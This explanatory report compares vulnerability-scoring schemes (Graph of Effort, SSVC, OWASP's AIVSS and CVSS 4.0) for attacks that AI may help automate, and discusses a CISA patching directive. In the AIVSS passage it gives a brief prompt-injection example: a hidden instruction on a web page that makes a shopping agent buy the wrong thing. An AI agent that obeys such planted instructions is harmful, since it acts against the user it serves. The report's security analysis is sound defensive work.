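*Graph of Effort* takes the lowest score among an attack's steps, which is a mistake because an attack is only as easy to automate as its hardest step. A vulnerability that is nearly impossible to exploit scores 0 if a chatbot can help with delivery. General-purpose models can help with at least one step of almost any attack, so almost everything should now score 0 under this rule. SSVC handles this correctly, because a single barrier is enough for a "no" on "Automatable".

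The result also depends on which steps the analyst skips. Exploiting the Juniper switch takes one command, and Mehra and colleagues say that ordinary automation software would suit this better than AI. Elsewhere they score a step 0 if simple automation is enough. If they had done that here, the switch would have scored 0, the most dangerous score, instead of 3, the least dangerous.

Taking the highest score would partly fix the problem, giving the login flaw 2 and the switch 3. But the questions would still assume that attackers need to train their own models. An attacker with a general-purpose agent needs no training data, so the differences between 1, 2 and 3 are no longer a good measure of effort. Mehra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked their scale against real attacks, and they leave open how much a low score should raise a CVSS score.

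The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from the security non-profit OWASP, rates vulnerabilities in AI systems, not the danger of attackers who use AI. If a hidden instruction on a web page could make a shopping agent buy the wrong thing, AIVSS would apply even if a person wrote the instruction. It would not apply to an ordinary flaw in a web server, even if many AI agents were attacking it.

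*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used AIVSS to rate threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people rated threats on the 11 Base metrics of CVSS version 4.0 and ten further factors, and 111 of their 120 ratings led to the same severity band as the original rater's. This high agreement suggests that people can apply a long list of questions consistently after a little practice, but it is not evidence that the bands match what attackers do.

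### The case for keeping CVSS

The directive sets deadlines for agencies, which know their own networks. A software vendor can't publish such a deadline because it doesn't know which customers expose the product to the internet. The vendor can publish a CVSS score and the metric values behind it, which show customers in any country how an attacker gets in and what the victim loses. Without CVSS as a shared standard, VulnCheck's rule would have no input, and agencies would have to judge more than half of all vulnerabilities by hand.

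Contracts and audits also depend on the score. An auditor can check the card industry's limit of 4.0 with a scanner, but checking deadlines under the directive also requires a reliable list of every exposed system. For this reason, CISA requires federal agencies to keep tagging their exposed systems and to confirm their public addresses every quarter.

Within a week of the directive, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, announced that it would make matching rules mandatory by 7 December. The directive binds other contractors only if their contracts say so, but CISA has told agencies to review those contracts. A company that sells to both the government and the card industry may soon have to meet both sets of requirements.

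Defenders of CVSS can also argue that users have never properly tested it, because few organisations fill in the Threat and Environmental metrics. The reason is probably the work involved. Version 4.0 has 14 Environmental metrics, whose values can differ for every system, while the directive requires one fact from the agency about each system.

Filling them in wouldn't always help much either. The firewall in FIRST's example lowers the score only from 9.3 to 8.7, so an organisation that fixes everything scored 7.0 or higher would treat the exposed system and the protected one the same. If neither vulnerability is in the catalog and both are automatable and give an attacker total control, the directive allows three days to fix the exposed system and 60 to fix the protected one.

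CVSS could still help rank vulnerabilities within the directive's categories, but the Base score would often be a poor tie-breaker. Verma and Hindman note that a team with 40 vulnerabilities due in three days still has to decide which to fix first, and their company, Securin, sells an index for that purpose. The Base score is free, but automatable vulnerabilities that give total control mostly have the same values for the metrics that affect the score most, so many of the 40 would score 9.8.
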